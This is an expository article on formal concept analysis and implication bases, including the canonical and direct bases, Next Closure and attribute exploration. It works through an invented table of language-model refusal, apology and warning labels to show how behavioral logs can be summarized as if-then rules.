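# Formal concept analysis and implication bases for summarizing language model behavior

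## What is formal concept analysis?

Formal concept analysis is a branch of applied mathematics that starts from a table of objects and their yes/no attributes. It produces a hierarchy of concepts and a set of if-then rules that hold for every object in the table. Researchers have used it in data mining, text mining, software development and chemistry. It might also help summarize the behavior of language models, which produce far more text than people can read.

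*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations, notes that reading everything in a large dataset is impractical. It recommends turning logs into structured data, such as binary flags, that an analyst can count and compare.

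Datasets of this kind already exist. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, put 60 language models through scripted conversations in which a user pushes the model to give up a correct fact, write a document it should refuse, or encourage a bad plan. Each of the roughly 1,000 transcripts has a label for whether the model held its position or gave in, plus any of 17 codes for its manner, such as warning the user or naming the user's feelings. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations, using 63 signals for single turns and eight types of failure.

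Both studies summarize their labels mainly through rates, correlations and pairs of labels that tend to occur together. A reviewer with time for only one page might prefer sentences like "whenever the model refuses, it also apologizes", each with the number of cases that support it. Formal concept analysis produces such sentences, and its theory gives a way to work out which ones follow from others.

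### Origins

Rudolf Wille, a mathematician in Darmstadt, introduced formal concept analysis in 1981. It builds on lattice theory, which Garrett Birkhoff and others developed in the 1930s. A lattice is an ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Wille thought the subject had drifted away from anyone who might use it. In the founding paper, reprinted as Wille (2009), *Restructuring Lattice Theory*, he complained of results reached by "elaborate mental gymnastics" and proposed interpreting the theory as concretely as possible, so that lattice theorists and potential users could talk to each other.

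Formal concept analysis builds on the old philosophical idea that a concept has an extension, the things that fall under it, and an intension, the properties those things share. Wille (2005), in *Formal Concept Analysis as Mathematical Theory of Concepts and Concept Hierarchies*, explains the mathematics as a model of this idea, meant to support rational communication between people. The standard textbook is Ganter and Wille (2024), *Formal Concept Analysis Mathematical Foundations*, now in its second edition.

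The if-then rules have a longer history. Database theorists, logicians, learning theorists and lattice theorists all worked on them, "often under mutual ignorance", according to *The joy of implications, aka pure Horn formulas* (Wild, 2014), a survey of the mathematics. Depending on the field, the same kind of rule is called a functional dependency, a pure Horn clause or an implication.

### A table of eight records

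The input to formal concept analysis is a formal context, which in practice is a table with one row per object, one column per attribute and a cross wherever the object has the attribute. It is written (G, M, I), where G is the set of objects, M is the set of attributes and I is the relation that links each object to the attributes it has. The letters come from the German words *Gegenstände*, *Merkmale* and *Inzidenzrelation*, as Willerton explains in the introductory blog post *Formal Concept Analysis*.

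For model behavior, each row is a behavioral record (one logged item, usually a prompt with the model's response). The columns are labels that a judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) has assigned to the records. The following invented table has eight records, t1 to t8, and five attributes: H (someone labeled the request harmful), M (the request is medical), R (the model refuses), A (the model apologizes) and W (the model adds a warning).

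| Record | H | M | R | A | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | × | | × | × | |
| t2 | × | × | × | × | × |
| t3 | | × | | | × |
| t4 | | | × | × | |
| t5 | | | | × | |
| t6 | | | | | × |
| t7 | | | | | |
| t8 | | | | × | × |

Strings of letters stand for sets, so HRA means {H, R, A}. The M in (G, M, I) is the set of all five attributes, while the M in the table is the single attribute "medical request".

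Formal concept analysis forms concepts from the attributes that objects share, shown as crosses in the table. If two objects both have an empty cell in the same column, the method does not count that as something in common. An analyst who wants shared absences to count has to add a column for them. For example, *FCA using the Concept Explorer in 2024* (Vargas-García and Wachtel, 2024), a short introduction built around a free program, has a small table of planets with one column for planets with a moon and another for planets without.

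### Closure

Two operations do all the work. Given a set of attributes, the first collects every record that has all of them. Given a set of records, the second collects every attribute that all of them share. These are the derivation operators, and by convention both carry the same mark, a prime:

- For a set X of attributes, X′ = {g in G : g has every attribute in X}.
- For a set Y of records, Y′ = {m in M : every record in Y has m}.

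Applying one operation after the other gives the closure. For H, the first step collects the records with a cross under H, which are t1 and t2, so H′ = {t1, t2}. The second step finds the attributes those records share. Record t1 has H, R and A, and t2 has all five attributes, so H″ = HRA. This means that every request labeled harmful in this table met with a refusal and an apology.

Closure never removes an attribute from the set it starts with, and adding attributes to that set never removes any from its closure. Applying closure a second time changes nothing. For example, closing HRA gives HRA again. The closure of the empty set is the set of attributes that all eight records share, which is empty because t7 has no attributes. If no record had all the attributes in some set, the closure of that set would, by convention, be the full list of attributes. This convention matters for reading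 rules later.

A set equal to its own closure is an intent. A table with five columns has 32 possible sets of attributes, but only eight are intents in this one: the empty set, A, W, AW, RA, HRA, MW and HMRAW. Intersecting rows is a quick way to find them. The intersection of a group of records' rows is the set of attributes those records share, so every intent is an intersection of rows, as Kuznetsov (2019) points out in *Ordered Sets for Data Analysis Part 1*, a university lecture text. Here each of the eight rows is already an intent, and intersecting them produces no new ones, though in real tables it usually does.

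### Concepts and their order

A formal concept is a pair (Y, X), where Y is a set of records and X, the intent, is a set of attributes, with Y′ = X and X′ = Y. This means Y contains exactly the records that have every attribute in X, and X contains exactly the attributes that all records in Y share. In the table, after reordering rows and columns if necessary, a concept is a block filled with crosses that can't be extended by another row or column without leaving a gap.

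The concept ({t1, t2, t4}, RA) could be called "apologetic refusals". It covers every refusal in the table, and all three include an apology. t1 and t2 respond to requests labeled harmful, but t4 does not. The concept ({t2, t8}, AW) is "responses with both an apology and a warning". Its two members share no other attributes: t2 refuses a harmful medical request, while t8 is not a refusal and responds to a request labeled neither harmful nor medical.

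Concepts are ordered from general to specific. One concept lies below another when its records are a subset of the other's or, equivalently, when its intent contains the other's, so a more specific concept has more attributes and fewer records.

| Intent | Records | Intents directly below |
|---|---|---|
| none | t1 to t8 | A, W |
| A | t1, t2, t4, t5, t8 | RA, AW |
| W | t2, t3, t6, t8 | AW, MW |
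| RA | t1, t2, t4 | HRA |
| AW | t2, t8 | HMRAW |
| MW | t2, t3 | HMRAW |
| HRA | t1, t2 | HMRAW |
| HMRAW | t2 | none |

The top concept covers every object and requires no attributes. Two branches lead down from it, one for apologies and one for warnings, and meet at AW. The apology branch also leads through refusals to refusals of harmful requests, and the warning branch also leads to medical requests. Every path ends at t2.

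The whole arrangement is called the concept lattice. It is a lattice because any two concepts have a most specific concept above them and a most general one below. For RA and AW, intersecting the intents gives the concept above, with intent A. Intersecting the records gives the concept below, which contains only t2 and has H and M as well as R, A and W. Wille's Basic Theorem guarantees such bounds for any collection of concepts, not just pairs, in every formal context. The theorem also includes the converse, that every complete lattice (one with bounds for every collection of its elements) is the concept lattice of some table. Kuznetsov traces the first part of the theorem to Birkhoff's earlier work.

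### Implications and support

An implication is a rule X → Y between two sets of attributes. It holds when every object with all the attributes in X also has all the attributes in Y. Equivalently, it holds exactly when the closure X″ contains Y, so H → RA holds because H″, computed above, contains both R and A. A single exception makes an implication fail. In the example, A → R fails because t5 and t8 apologize without refusing, even though three of the five responses with an apology are refusals.

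The support of an implication is the number of objects that have every attribute in its premise. Because the implication has no exceptions, these objects also have every attribute in its conclusion.

| Implication | In words | Support |
|---|---|---|
| R → A | Every refusal includes an apology | 3 |
| H → RA | The model refuses every request labeled harmful, with an apology | 2 |
| M → W | Every response to a medical request has a warning | 2 |
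| MA → HRW | A response to a medical request that includes an apology is always a refusal of a harmful request, with a warning | 1 |

Only t2 supports the last rule, which is too little evidence of a regularity. If t2 were deleted, the rule would still hold, but with zero support, because no remaining record would combine M and A and so none could break it. Wild gives a supermarket example in which an implication about customers who buy butter and bread can be valid simply because many shopping baskets do not contain both. This is why Vargas-García and Wachtel call attention to the count that the Concept Explorer program prints before each rule. Among their planets, the rule "medium-sized planets are far from the sun and have a moon" is exact and has a support of two, Uranus and Neptune. The program prints rules with no supporting objects in red.

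A rule with zero support can still be useful. Wille analyzes eight dictionary words for triangles and finds, among other things, that no triangle is both acute and obtuse. Formally, this is an implication with an impossible premise, and it is a truth of geometry. In a behavioral table, an unsupported rule may reflect a real incompatibility or a gap in the sample. The table alone does not show which, so someone has to know the subject or look for the missing case.

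### Why the lattice and the rules are interchangeable

The lattice and the implications carry the same information about the attributes, and it is possible to recover either from the other.

The rules are easy to read from the lattice. For example, R → A holds because every intent that contains R (RA, HRA and HMRAW) also contains A. In general, X → Y holds when X″, the smallest intent that contains X, also includes Y.

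In the other direction, the intents are exactly the sets of attributes that break no valid rule, where a set breaks a rule if it contains the premise but lacks part of the conclusion. Suppose X → Y is a valid rule. Every intent is an intersection of rows, so if an intent contains X, each of those rows contains X and therefore Y, and the intent contains Y too. Conversely, if a set S is not an intent, then S″ is larger than S, so S breaks the valid rule S → S″. For example, HW is not an intent because it breaks H → RA.

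Kuznetsov proves that if you start from any set and keep adding the conclusions of valid rules whose premises it contains until nothing new can be added, the result is exactly the set's closure. Wild shows that, even without a table, any set of implications defines a closure operator and any closure operator can be generated by some set of implications.

The phrase "about the attributes" matters because frequencies are lost. Adding a thousand copies of t5 would not change the eight intents or the valid rules. Neither would deleting t5, since A is still the intersection of t4 and t8. But deleting t4 would remove the intent RA and make R → H valid, so a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the model refuses only harmful requests.

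Wille would probably have given the reviewer a diagram instead of a list of implications. In a labeled drawing of the lattice, a reader can follow the lines upward from any object to its attributes. In one of Wille's examples, 48 young people had explained in interviews why goods differ in price, and researchers had classified their reasons under five headings. The diagram shows that "size, beauty" belongs to the 10- and 11-year-olds and that production costs and supply and demand dominate among those aged 18 and 19. These answers are also labeled responses, and a list of implications alone would not show who gave which answer.

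Diagrams become unreadable as the number of labels grows, though. Five labels allow at most 32 intents, but the 17 manner codes in Parikh's study allow up to 131,072, and a diagram of even a small fraction of those would be too crowded to read. Reviewers can read each rule on its own, however many there are, and can start with the rules that have the most support. They can also dispute a rule with a single counterexample, as when one refusal without an apology disproves R → A.

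The reviewer needs a short list of valid rules from which all the others follow. The smallest such list is the canonical basis. A complete list would be too repetitive to help. Even the eight-record table has 454 valid implications whose conclusion adds something to the premise, and most of them are restatements, such as H → R, H → A and HR → A.

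## What is an implication basis, and how is the smallest one found?

An implication basis is a list of valid rules from which all other valid rules follow. The smallest basis for the eight-record table has five rules. Finding a basis requires a test for whether one rule follows from others.

### When one rule follows from others

An implication follows from a list of implications if it holds in every table where the whole list holds. Nobody can inspect every possible table, but there are two ways to check whether an implication follows without doing so.

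One is to derive the rule with Armstrong's rules, three patterns of inference that carry the name of the computer scientist William Armstrong. For any sets of attributes X, Y, Z and V:

- X → X always holds.
- If X → Y holds, so does X ∪ Z → Y.
- If X → Y and Y ∪ Z → V hold, so does X ∪ Z → V.

The second pattern adds conditions to a premise, which can never create an exception. The third chains rules. With Z empty, it turns H → R and R → A into H → A. It also turns M → W and AMW → HR into MA → HR, because a medical request already guarantees the warning in the longer premise. Kuznetsov proves that the three patterns derive everything that follows from a list of implications, and nothing else.

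The other way is more mechanical. It computes a closure as before, but with only the listed rules. To test whether X → Y follows from the list, it starts with X and keeps adding conclusions until nothing changes. Wild shows that the rule follows exactly when the final set contains Y. Logicians call this procedure forward chaining.

Suppose the list contains only R → A, H → RA and M → W, and we want to know whether RW → M follows. The first rule adds A to RW, giving RAW, and then no other rule applies. RAW doesn't contain M, so RW → M doesn't follow. A record with exactly the attributes R, A and W is a counterexample, because it satisfies all three rules but not RW → M.

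Programs can run this test quickly with LinClosure, an algorithm from database theory that Kuznetsov describes. For each rule, LinClosure keeps a count of the premise attributes that are still missing, and it adds the rule's conclusion when the count reaches zero. The running time grows roughly in proportion to the total length of the rules.

### What makes a list a basis

*On the Usability of Probably Approximately Correct Implication Bases* (Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov, 2017) gives the standard definitions. A basis is a list of rules that is sound, meaning every rule in it holds in the table, and complete, meaning every rule that holds in the table follows from it. Equivalently, a list is a basis if the sets of attributes that obey all its rules are exactly the table's intents.

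Bases are easy to find if length doesn't matter. The list of all rules X → X″, one for each of the 32 sets of attributes, is a basis, though a useless summary. A basis is irredundant if taking away any rule makes it incomplete, and minimal if no other basis has fewer rules. Every minimal basis is irredundant, but the reverse isn't true. Here is an irredundant basis of the example with six rules:

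R → A, H → R, M → W, MA → H, RW → H, HW → M

If any one of these six rules is removed, some valid rule no longer follows. But the single rule RW → M could replace the last two, leaving five. Deleting redundant rules one at a time can therefore leave more rules than necessary. Wild's remedy is to extend every conclusion to the full closure of its premise before deleting redundant rules, which always produces a minimal basis. In the example, the extended list contains H → RA and RW → HMA. The rule with premise HW follows from those two, so it can be deleted.

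### Pseudo-intents and the canonical basis

The canonical basis is a particular minimal basis that the table determines uniquely. Its premises are the pseudo-intents. A set P of attributes is a pseudo-intent if it meets two conditions:

- P is not an intent, so its closure P″ contains at least one attribute that P lacks.
- For every pseudo-intent Q that is strictly smaller than P and lies inside it, P also contains the closure Q″.

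The definition of a pseudo-intent refers to other pseudo-intents, but only smaller ones, so we can work upward from the empty set. A set needs its own rule only if it still isn't closed after the rules for smaller sets have added all they can. The canonical basis consists of the rules P → P″ for all pseudo-intents P. By convention, the written conclusion leaves out attributes already in the premise.

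In the example, the empty set, A, and W are all intents. The other single attributes, H, M, and R, are not intents and contain no smaller pseudo-intents, so they are pseudo-intents. Their closures are HRA, MW, and RA, respectively.

These three results mean that any further pseudo-intent containing R must also contain A, one containing H must also contain R and A, and one containing M must also contain W. The only pairs that meet these conditions are RA, MW and AW, and all three are intents. The only sets of size three that meet them are HRA, AMW and RAW. HRA is an intent, but AMW and RAW are not, so they are pseudo-intents. Only t2 has all the attributes in AMW, and only t2 has all those in RAW, so the closure of each is the full set.

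At size four, the sets HRAW and MRAW satisfy the conditions on H, M and R, but both contain RAW. To be pseudo-intents, they would also have to contain the closure of RAW, which has five attributes, so neither is one. The full set is an intent, so the search ends there.

| Rule | In words | Support |
|---|---|---|
| R → A | Every refusal includes an apology | 3 |
| H → RA | The model refuses every request labeled harmful, with an apology | 2 |
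| M → W | Every response to a medical request has a warning | 2 |
| AMW → HR | A response to a medical request with an apology and a warning is always a refusal of a harmful request | 1 |
| RAW → HM | A refusal with an apology and a warning always answers a harmful medical request | 1 |

Only t2 supports the last two rules, but a reviewer can't just remove them from the basis. The remaining rules wouldn't determine whether the table contains a refusal with an apology and a warning that has nothing to do with medicine.

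### Why no basis can have fewer rules

Guigues and Duquenne (1986) proved in *Familles minimales d'implications informatives résultant d'un tableau de données binaires* that the canonical basis is a basis and that no basis of the same table has fewer rules. Many writers call it the Duquenne-Guigues basis after them, or the stem base. According to Kuznetsov, the original definition used "nodes of irredundancy", and the equivalent definition through pseudo-intents came later. The database theorist David Maier independently found equivalent results, as Wild explains.

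The canonical basis is sound because every set implies its own closure. To show that it is also complete, suppose some set S obeys every rule in the basis but is not an intent. Then S contains the closure of every pseudo-intent strictly inside it, and since S isn't closed, S is itself a pseudo-intent. The basis therefore includes the rule S → S″, which S breaks, contradicting the assumption that S obeys every rule. So only intents obey all the rules, and the basis is complete.

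The proof of minimality starts with any other basis of the same table. Each pseudo-intent P must break at least one rule in that basis, because only intents obey all of them. The remaining step is to show that two different pseudo-intents, P and Q, cannot break the same rule.

- If P lies inside Q, then Q contains P″, by the definition of a pseudo-intent. Any valid rule whose premise is in P has its conclusion in P″, and therefore in Q. So Q doesn't break it.
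- If neither lies inside the other, their intersection obeys every rule in the canonical basis and is therefore an intent. A rule that both of them broke would have its premise in that intersection. Its conclusion would have to be there too, and then neither set would break it.

Each pseudo-intent therefore needs its own rule, so five pseudo-intents need five rules. For example, R lies inside RAW, but a valid rule with premise R can add only A, which RAW already contains, so RAW needs another rule. A single rule can't work for both AMW and RAW either, because its premise would have to lie inside their overlap, AW, which is an intent, and no valid rule with a premise inside AW adds anything outside it.

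### Fewest rules, but not the shortest

The theorem concerns only the number of rules, so their premises can be longer than necessary. The premise of AMW → HR could be shortened to MA, which has the same closure because M → W already supplies the warning. Similarly, RW could replace RAW. The extra attributes are there because a pseudo-intent must contain the closures of the smaller pseudo-intents inside it.

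This can mislead a reader who has not worked through the definition. "A response to a medical request with an apology and a warning" sounds as if the warning made a difference, when in this table every response to a medical request has one. It is safe to drop such attributes. If two premises have the same closure, one inside the other, they describe exactly the same records, so the shorter rule has the same support. The result is a list that is easier to read and still has only five rules:

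R → A, H → RA, M → W, MA → HRW, RW → HMA

An analyst can go further and shorten the conclusions as well. Wild calls a basis optimum if the total number of attributes in its premises and conclusions is as small as possible, and proves that every optimum basis is also minimal. One for this table is

R → A, H → R, M → W, MA → H, RW → M

This basis has 12 letters, compared with 17 in the canonical basis. No basis can have fewer, because five rules need at least five letters for their conclusions, and the shortest possible premises here have seven letters in total.

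This version may not be the best one for a reviewer, though. The second rule no longer mentions the apology. The reader has to combine RW → M with R → A and MA → H to find out that a refusal with a warning always answers a request labeled harmful. Optimum bases are also hard to compute in general, while trimming one premise at a time is easy.

Wild considers any minimal basis as good as the canonical one for practical purposes and sees the canonical one's extra merit as theoretical. That seems right for summaries of model behavior. Pseudo-intents are useful for finding the rules and proving that no basis can have fewer, but the list a reviewer reads would be better with short premises and full conclusions.

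### The Next Closure algorithm

Working through the sets by size is practical for five attributes. For a larger table, a program could close every set of attributes and discard duplicates, but it would have to check each result against a list that might be exponentially long. Bernhard Ganter's Next Closure algorithm avoids the list. Priss, in *Formal Concept Analysis Algorithms*, counts it among the first algorithms in the field and dates its publication to 1984.

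The algorithm generates the intents in a fixed order, called the lectic order, and computes each one directly from the one before. The course notes *Closure Systems and Implications* explain this order with binary numbers. The attributes can be put in any fixed sequence, such as H, M, R, A, W. Each set is then written as a binary number, with 1 for an attribute that is present and 0 for one that is absent, so RA becomes 00110 and MW becomes 01001. The lectic order sorts the sets from the smallest number to the largest, so RA comes before MW, and every set comes after all of its proper subsets.

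To find the next intent after a set S, the algorithm tries the attributes from last to first, skipping those already in S. For each attribute i, it does the following:

1. Remove from S every attribute that comes after i in the sequence, and add i.
2. Compute the closure of the result.
3. Accept this closure as the next intent if it adds no attribute that comes before i. Otherwise, return to S and try the next attribute to the left.

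The check in step 3 prevents the algorithm from skipping sets. Adding an attribute further to the left would make the number jump past sets the algorithm still has to examine.

When S = RA, the algorithm first tries adding W. The closure of RAW is the full set, which adds H and M. Both come before W, so the algorithm rejects this attempt. It skips A and R because they are already in S, and tries M next. Removing R and A and adding M gives M alone, whose closure is MW. This closure adds only W, which comes after M, so MW is the next intent.

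With a small change, the same loop produces the canonical basis. The program starts with an empty list of rules, and in step 2 it closes sets under the rules found so far instead of computing the closure in the table. Each time it reaches a new set P, it compares P with P″. If they are equal, P is an intent; otherwise, P is a pseudo-intent, and the program adds P → P″ to the list before moving on. It stops when it reaches the full set of attributes.

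| Step | Set reached | Closure in the table | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | |
| 2 | W | W | |
| 3 | A | A | |
| 4 | AW | AW | |
| 5 | R | RA | R → A |
| 6 | RA | RA | |
| 7 | RAW | HMRAW | RAW → HM |
| 8 | M | MW | M → W |
| 9 | MW | MW | |
| 10 | AMW | HMRAW | AMW → HR |
| 11 | H | HRA | H → RA |
| 12 | HRA | HRA | |
| 13 | HMRAW | HMRAW | |

After step 5, the program tries RW, which is neither an intent nor a pseudo-intent. The new rule R → A extends RW to RAW. This adds A, which comes before W, so the program rejects the result and goes on to RA.

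The method works because it reaches subsets before the sets that contain them. When it reaches a set, it has already found every pseudo-intent strictly inside that set, so the list contains all the rules needed to test it. The sets that pass are exactly the intents and the pseudo-intents. Kuznetsov notes that the intersection of any two of these sets is also an intent or a pseudo-intent, which is the property Next Closure requires.

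The program stores only the current set and the rules, but it has to visit all eight intents to find the five pseudo-intents. It also has to visit every intent in larger tables, where the intents can vastly outnumber the rules.

### Rules that work in one pass

A minimal basis leaves some consequences for the reader to work out. Suppose a reviewer wants to know what follows when a request labeled harmful gets a warning. The canonical basis has no rule with premise HW, so the reviewer has to apply H → RA first, which extends the set to HRAW, and then RAW → HM, which adds M.

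The canonical direct basis removes this second step. It is the smallest basis from which a single pass over the rules gives the full closure of any set, according to Kahn and Bazin (2018), in *Average Size of Implicational Bases*. Researchers had proposed it under five separate definitions before anyone proved them equivalent. For the example, it has seven rules:

R → A, H → RA, M → W, MA → HR, MR → H, RW → HM, HW → M

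The premises are the proper premises of the table. A set is a proper premise if its closure contains an attribute that is neither in the set nor in the closure of any proper subset. MR is one, because R alone gives A and M alone gives W, but only the two together give H. HM is not, although its closure is the full set, because H alone gives R and A, and M alone gives W.

We can find proper premises one conclusion at a time. If the conclusion is M, a valid premise must exclude every record without M, so it must contain at least one attribute that each of those records lacks. Record t1 lacks only M and W, so any premise that doesn't contain M must contain W. Record t8 has A and W, so the premise also needs H or R. The smallest candidates are therefore HW and RW, and both also exclude the other records without M. Finding the smallest sets that share at least one element with each of several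 given sets is a well-known problem in computer science, where such sets are called minimal hypergraph transversals.

Which basis is better depends on its use. Someone who reads the whole list will prefer five rules to seven. Kuznetsov points out that the direct basis, despite its size, can be more efficient in practice for a program that answers many queries.

According to *Ordered direct implicational basis of a finite closure system* (2011), the D-basis needs only one pass if the program applies the rules in a suitable order, with each rule acting on the result of the earlier ones. *Computing the D-base and D-relation in finite closure systems* (2024) describes the D-basis as part of the canonical direct basis and generally much smaller.

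In the example, MR → H and HW → M drop out. R → A leads from MR to a set that contains MA, and H → RA leads from HW to one that contains RW, so the remaining rules can complete both closures. If the single-attribute rules are applied first, the five remaining rules give every closure in one pass. The canonical basis also does this in this example when its rules are applied in the order of the earlier table. But *Ordered direct implicational basis of a finite closure system* includes a canonical basis for which no order works.

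### Horn rules and functional dependencies

Logicians know implications as Horn rules. A Horn rule has a conjunction of conditions as its premise and at most one conclusion, so H → RA is shorthand for two Horn rules, H → R and H → A. Ganter, Rudolph and Stumme (2019) write in *Explaining Data with Formal Concept Analysis* that a logician might regard the logic of attributes as a fragment of propositional logic.

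The correspondence extends to the bases. Splitting the seven rules of the canonical direct basis so that each has a single conclusion gives ten Horn rules. Wild proves that these are exactly the prime implicates, which are the consequences that stop being valid if any part is removed. Logicians' methods for finding prime implicates therefore also find the direct basis.

"At most one conclusion" includes rules with no conclusion, such as "no response to a medical request includes an apology". *Compactly generating all satisfying truth assignments of a Horn formula* (2010) separates these negative clauses from ordinary implications. Formal concept analysis can nearly express them, because it treats a premise that no record satisfies as implying every attribute. If t2 were deleted, for example, MA would imply all five attributes in the table. This implication would still allow one imaginary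 record that the negative clause forbids, the record with all five attributes.

Implications also can't express "either/or", because each side is a conjunction. If t5 were deleted from the table, every remaining apology would come with a refusal or a warning, which a reviewer might well want to know. But the intents would stay the same, and so would the canonical basis. It would still allow an apology on its own, even though the table no longer contained one.

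In databases, the counterpart of an implication is a functional dependency, where X → Y means that any two rows with the same values for X also have the same values for Y. In an example Wild borrows from the computer scientist Jeffrey Ullman, the hour and room in a university timetable together determine the course, because two courses can't meet in the same room at the same time.

Kuznetsov translates the functional dependencies of a database directly into implications, using a new table whose objects are pairs of database rows. A pair has a cross under an attribute if the two rows have the same value for it. The implications of this table are exactly the functional dependencies of the database, so Armstrong's rules, LinClosure and the methods for removing redundant rules work for both.

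The two readings still give different results on the same yes/no table. In the example, R → A holds as an implication but fails as a functional dependency, because t5 and t7 have the same value for R (neither is a refusal) and only t5 includes an apology. An analyst who uses a functional-dependency tool to find implications among behavioral labels has to convert the table first, or the tool will find functional dependencies instead.

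## How does attribute exploration work, and who can answer its questions?

A canonical basis describes the logged records exactly, but those records are only a sample of what the model does. In the eight-record table, every refusal with an apology and a warning answers a harmful medical request (RAW → HM), but only one record, t2, supports this rule. The model may well refuse other requests in the same way, in which case the rule doesn't hold for the model in general.

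Attribute exploration tests whether such rules hold beyond the data at hand. An expert, which may be a person, a program or a language model, considers candidate rules one at a time and accepts or rejects each. To reject a rule, the expert must supply a counterexample, which is added to the table. Ganter introduced the method in 1984, in the same paper as Next Closure, and the two share most of their steps.

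### The procedure

Exploration starts with a table of examples, which may be empty, and an empty list of accepted rules. It goes through the sets of attributes that obey the accepted rules, in lectic order, and does the following for each set P:

1. Compute P″ in the current table. If P″ equals P, move on to the next set.
2. Otherwise, ask the expert whether P → P″ holds for every possible object, including those outside the table.
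3. If the expert accepts the rule, add it to the list and move on to the next set.
4. If the expert rejects it, add the counterexample to the table and return to step 1 with the same P.

The run stops when it reaches the full set of attributes. A counterexample must have every attribute in P, lack at least one in P″, and satisfy all the rules the expert has already accepted. The procedure never has to start over because, as the textbook chapter *Attribute exploration* explains, adding an object that satisfies the accepted rules leaves the pseudo-intents found so far unchanged.

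Suppose the expert knows the model well and the run starts from the eight records, with the attributes in the same sequence as before (H, M, R, A, W). The expert gets seven questions:

| | Question | Answer | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R → A | yes | |
| 2 | RAW → HM | no | t9, with RAW: the model declines to pick a stock, apologizes and warns about losses |
| 3 | M → W | yes | |
| 4 | AMW → HR | no | t10, with AMW: the model apologizes for a mistake about a dosage, then answers with a warning |
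| 5 | MRAW → H | no | t11, with MRAW: the model declines to diagnose a rash, apologizes and warns against waiting |
| 6 | H → RA | yes | |
| 7 | HRAW → M | no | t12, with HRAW: the model declines to explain how to pick a neighbor's lock, apologizes and warns that it is illegal |

Questions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 are the five rules of the canonical basis. Questions 5 and 7 are narrower versions of rules that failed. Question 5 is whether a medical refusal with an apology and a warning implies a harmful request (MRAW → H). This followed from AMW → HR, so it needed no separate question until t10 refuted that rule. Question 7 arose in the same way when RAW → HM failed.

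Three rules remain, and the enlarged table has 12 intents instead of eight. The rules now fall into two unconnected groups, one linking harmful requests, refusals and apologies, and the other linking medical requests and warnings. Two other rules connected these groups in the original table, but both depended on t2 alone, which was the only refusal with a warning and the only response to a medical request that included an apology.

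The number of questions depends partly on which counterexamples the expert picks. If the expert answered question 2 with a record that has MRAW, the next question would be RAW → M, and a record with HRAW would refute it. Those two records would also settle questions 5 and 7. The run would then take six questions and three counterexamples and end with the same three rules.

Because pseudo-intents tend to be large, the questions are often longer than necessary. Question 2 could leave out the apology, for example. *Attribute exploration* recommends offering the expert shortened versions, along with the attribute combinations that a counterexample could still have. ConImp, one of the oldest programs for the method, provides some support for both.

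### What a reliable expert guarantees

*A General Form of Attribute Exploration* (Borchmann, 2018) defines an expert by two conditions. The expert either accepts a given implication or provides a counterexample, and no counterexample violates an implication the expert accepts. With such an expert and a finite set of attributes, the exploration always ends. The accepted implications then form the canonical basis of the whole domain, and every implication that doesn't follow from them has a counterexample in the table. The expert is never asked a question whose answer follows from earlier answers, and accepts no more implications than the smallest basis contains.

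The domain can be infinite. *Attribute exploration* works through all the ways to place two squares of equal size in the plane, using six attributes such as "overlap", "parallel" and "common vertex". The exploration starts with nine drawings, and the expert accepts the proposed rule in seven of nine questions. In all nine drawings, overlapping squares with a common vertex are also parallel and share an edge. Rotating one square about the common vertex breaks that rule, a case that whoever collected the drawings had apparently overlooked. At the end, 11 drawings satisfy exactly the same rules as the infinite domain.

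Borchmann's conditions require the expert to be consistent, but not to be right about the world. If an expert always believes that the model apologizes when it refuses, the resulting basis will be complete and as short as possible, and it will include that belief as a rule even if it is false. The theorem guarantees that the basis describes everything the expert accepts, but whether the rules are true depends on how the expert arrives at the answers.

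### Putting a question to a language model

A search for counterexamples can serve as the expert. A person or another model writes prompts meant to break the rule, runs the model under study on them, and passes the responses to the judge for labeling. If even one response refuses without apologizing, the answer to question 1 is no. This is more direct than asking the model whether it always apologizes when it refuses, which would produce only a self-report.

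It is much easier to search for counterexamples to some rules than to others. The searcher controls H and M, which describe the request, but not R, A and W, which describe the response. Any medical request can test M → W. To test MRAW → H, the searcher needs harmless medical requests that the model refuses with an apology and a warning, and may have to try a great many prompts to find a few.

An exception shows that the rule is false if the labels are right, but a search that finds none doesn't prove the rule true. If the model breaks a rule in a share p of the cases that satisfy its premise, the chance of seeing no exception in n independent cases of this kind is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So 300 cases without an exception are good evidence that the rule fails less than 1% of the time on prompts of the kind tested, but no evidence about kinds of prompts that nobody thought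 to test. Attribute exploration records only a plain yes for an accepted rule, so it would be sensible to store the number and type of attempts with each one.

A wrong yes also does more than add one bad rule to the list, because it can keep later questions from being asked. Suppose the search had failed to find t9, and the expert had accepted RAW → HM. Questions 5 and 7 would never come up, because the accepted rule already implies their answers. The run would end after five questions with four rules, which would exclude three combinations of attributes that the model does produce (RAW, MRAW and HRAW). Nothing in the output would reveal the mistake. Rules with little support in the original table are therefore worth the longest searches, especially if they come early in the run.

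### Experts with partial knowledge

The basic procedure requires one expert to know the whole list of attributes and every possible object, which *Towards Collaborative Conceptual Exploration* (2017) calls an impractical limitation. Researchers have relaxed this requirement in several ways, each of which keeps a different part of the guarantee.

The smallest change is to start with background knowledge, meaning rules that the expert would accept anyway. If a labeling guide defines a refusal as always including an apology, R → A can go on the list at the start, and the example takes six questions instead of seven. The background rules and the accepted rules together are still complete, and the procedure still adds as few rules as possible. This only works if the background rules are true, since the procedure never tests them.

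Borchmann also allows incomplete counterexamples, in which the expert lists some attributes that the object certainly has and some that it certainly lacks, and leaves the rest open. The object must certainly have every attribute in the premise and certainly lack at least one in the conclusion. The accepted rules can then settle some of the open attributes. Suppose the expert has accepted R → A and M → W and describes a record only as a refusal without a warning. The first rule implies that the record includes an apology. The second implies that it isn't a response to a medical request, since it would then need a warning. Whether anyone labeled the request harmful remains open.

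With a finite list of attributes, this version still ends with a complete description of what the expert accepts and asks no redundant questions. The number of accepted rules is smallest only if the program always chooses a smallest undecided premise and asks about the largest conclusion still possible. Borchmann and Ganter (2015), in *Abstract Attribute Exploration with Partial Object Descriptions*, call the basic method simple and transparent, but say that it gets harder when background knowledge and partly described counterexamples are combined.

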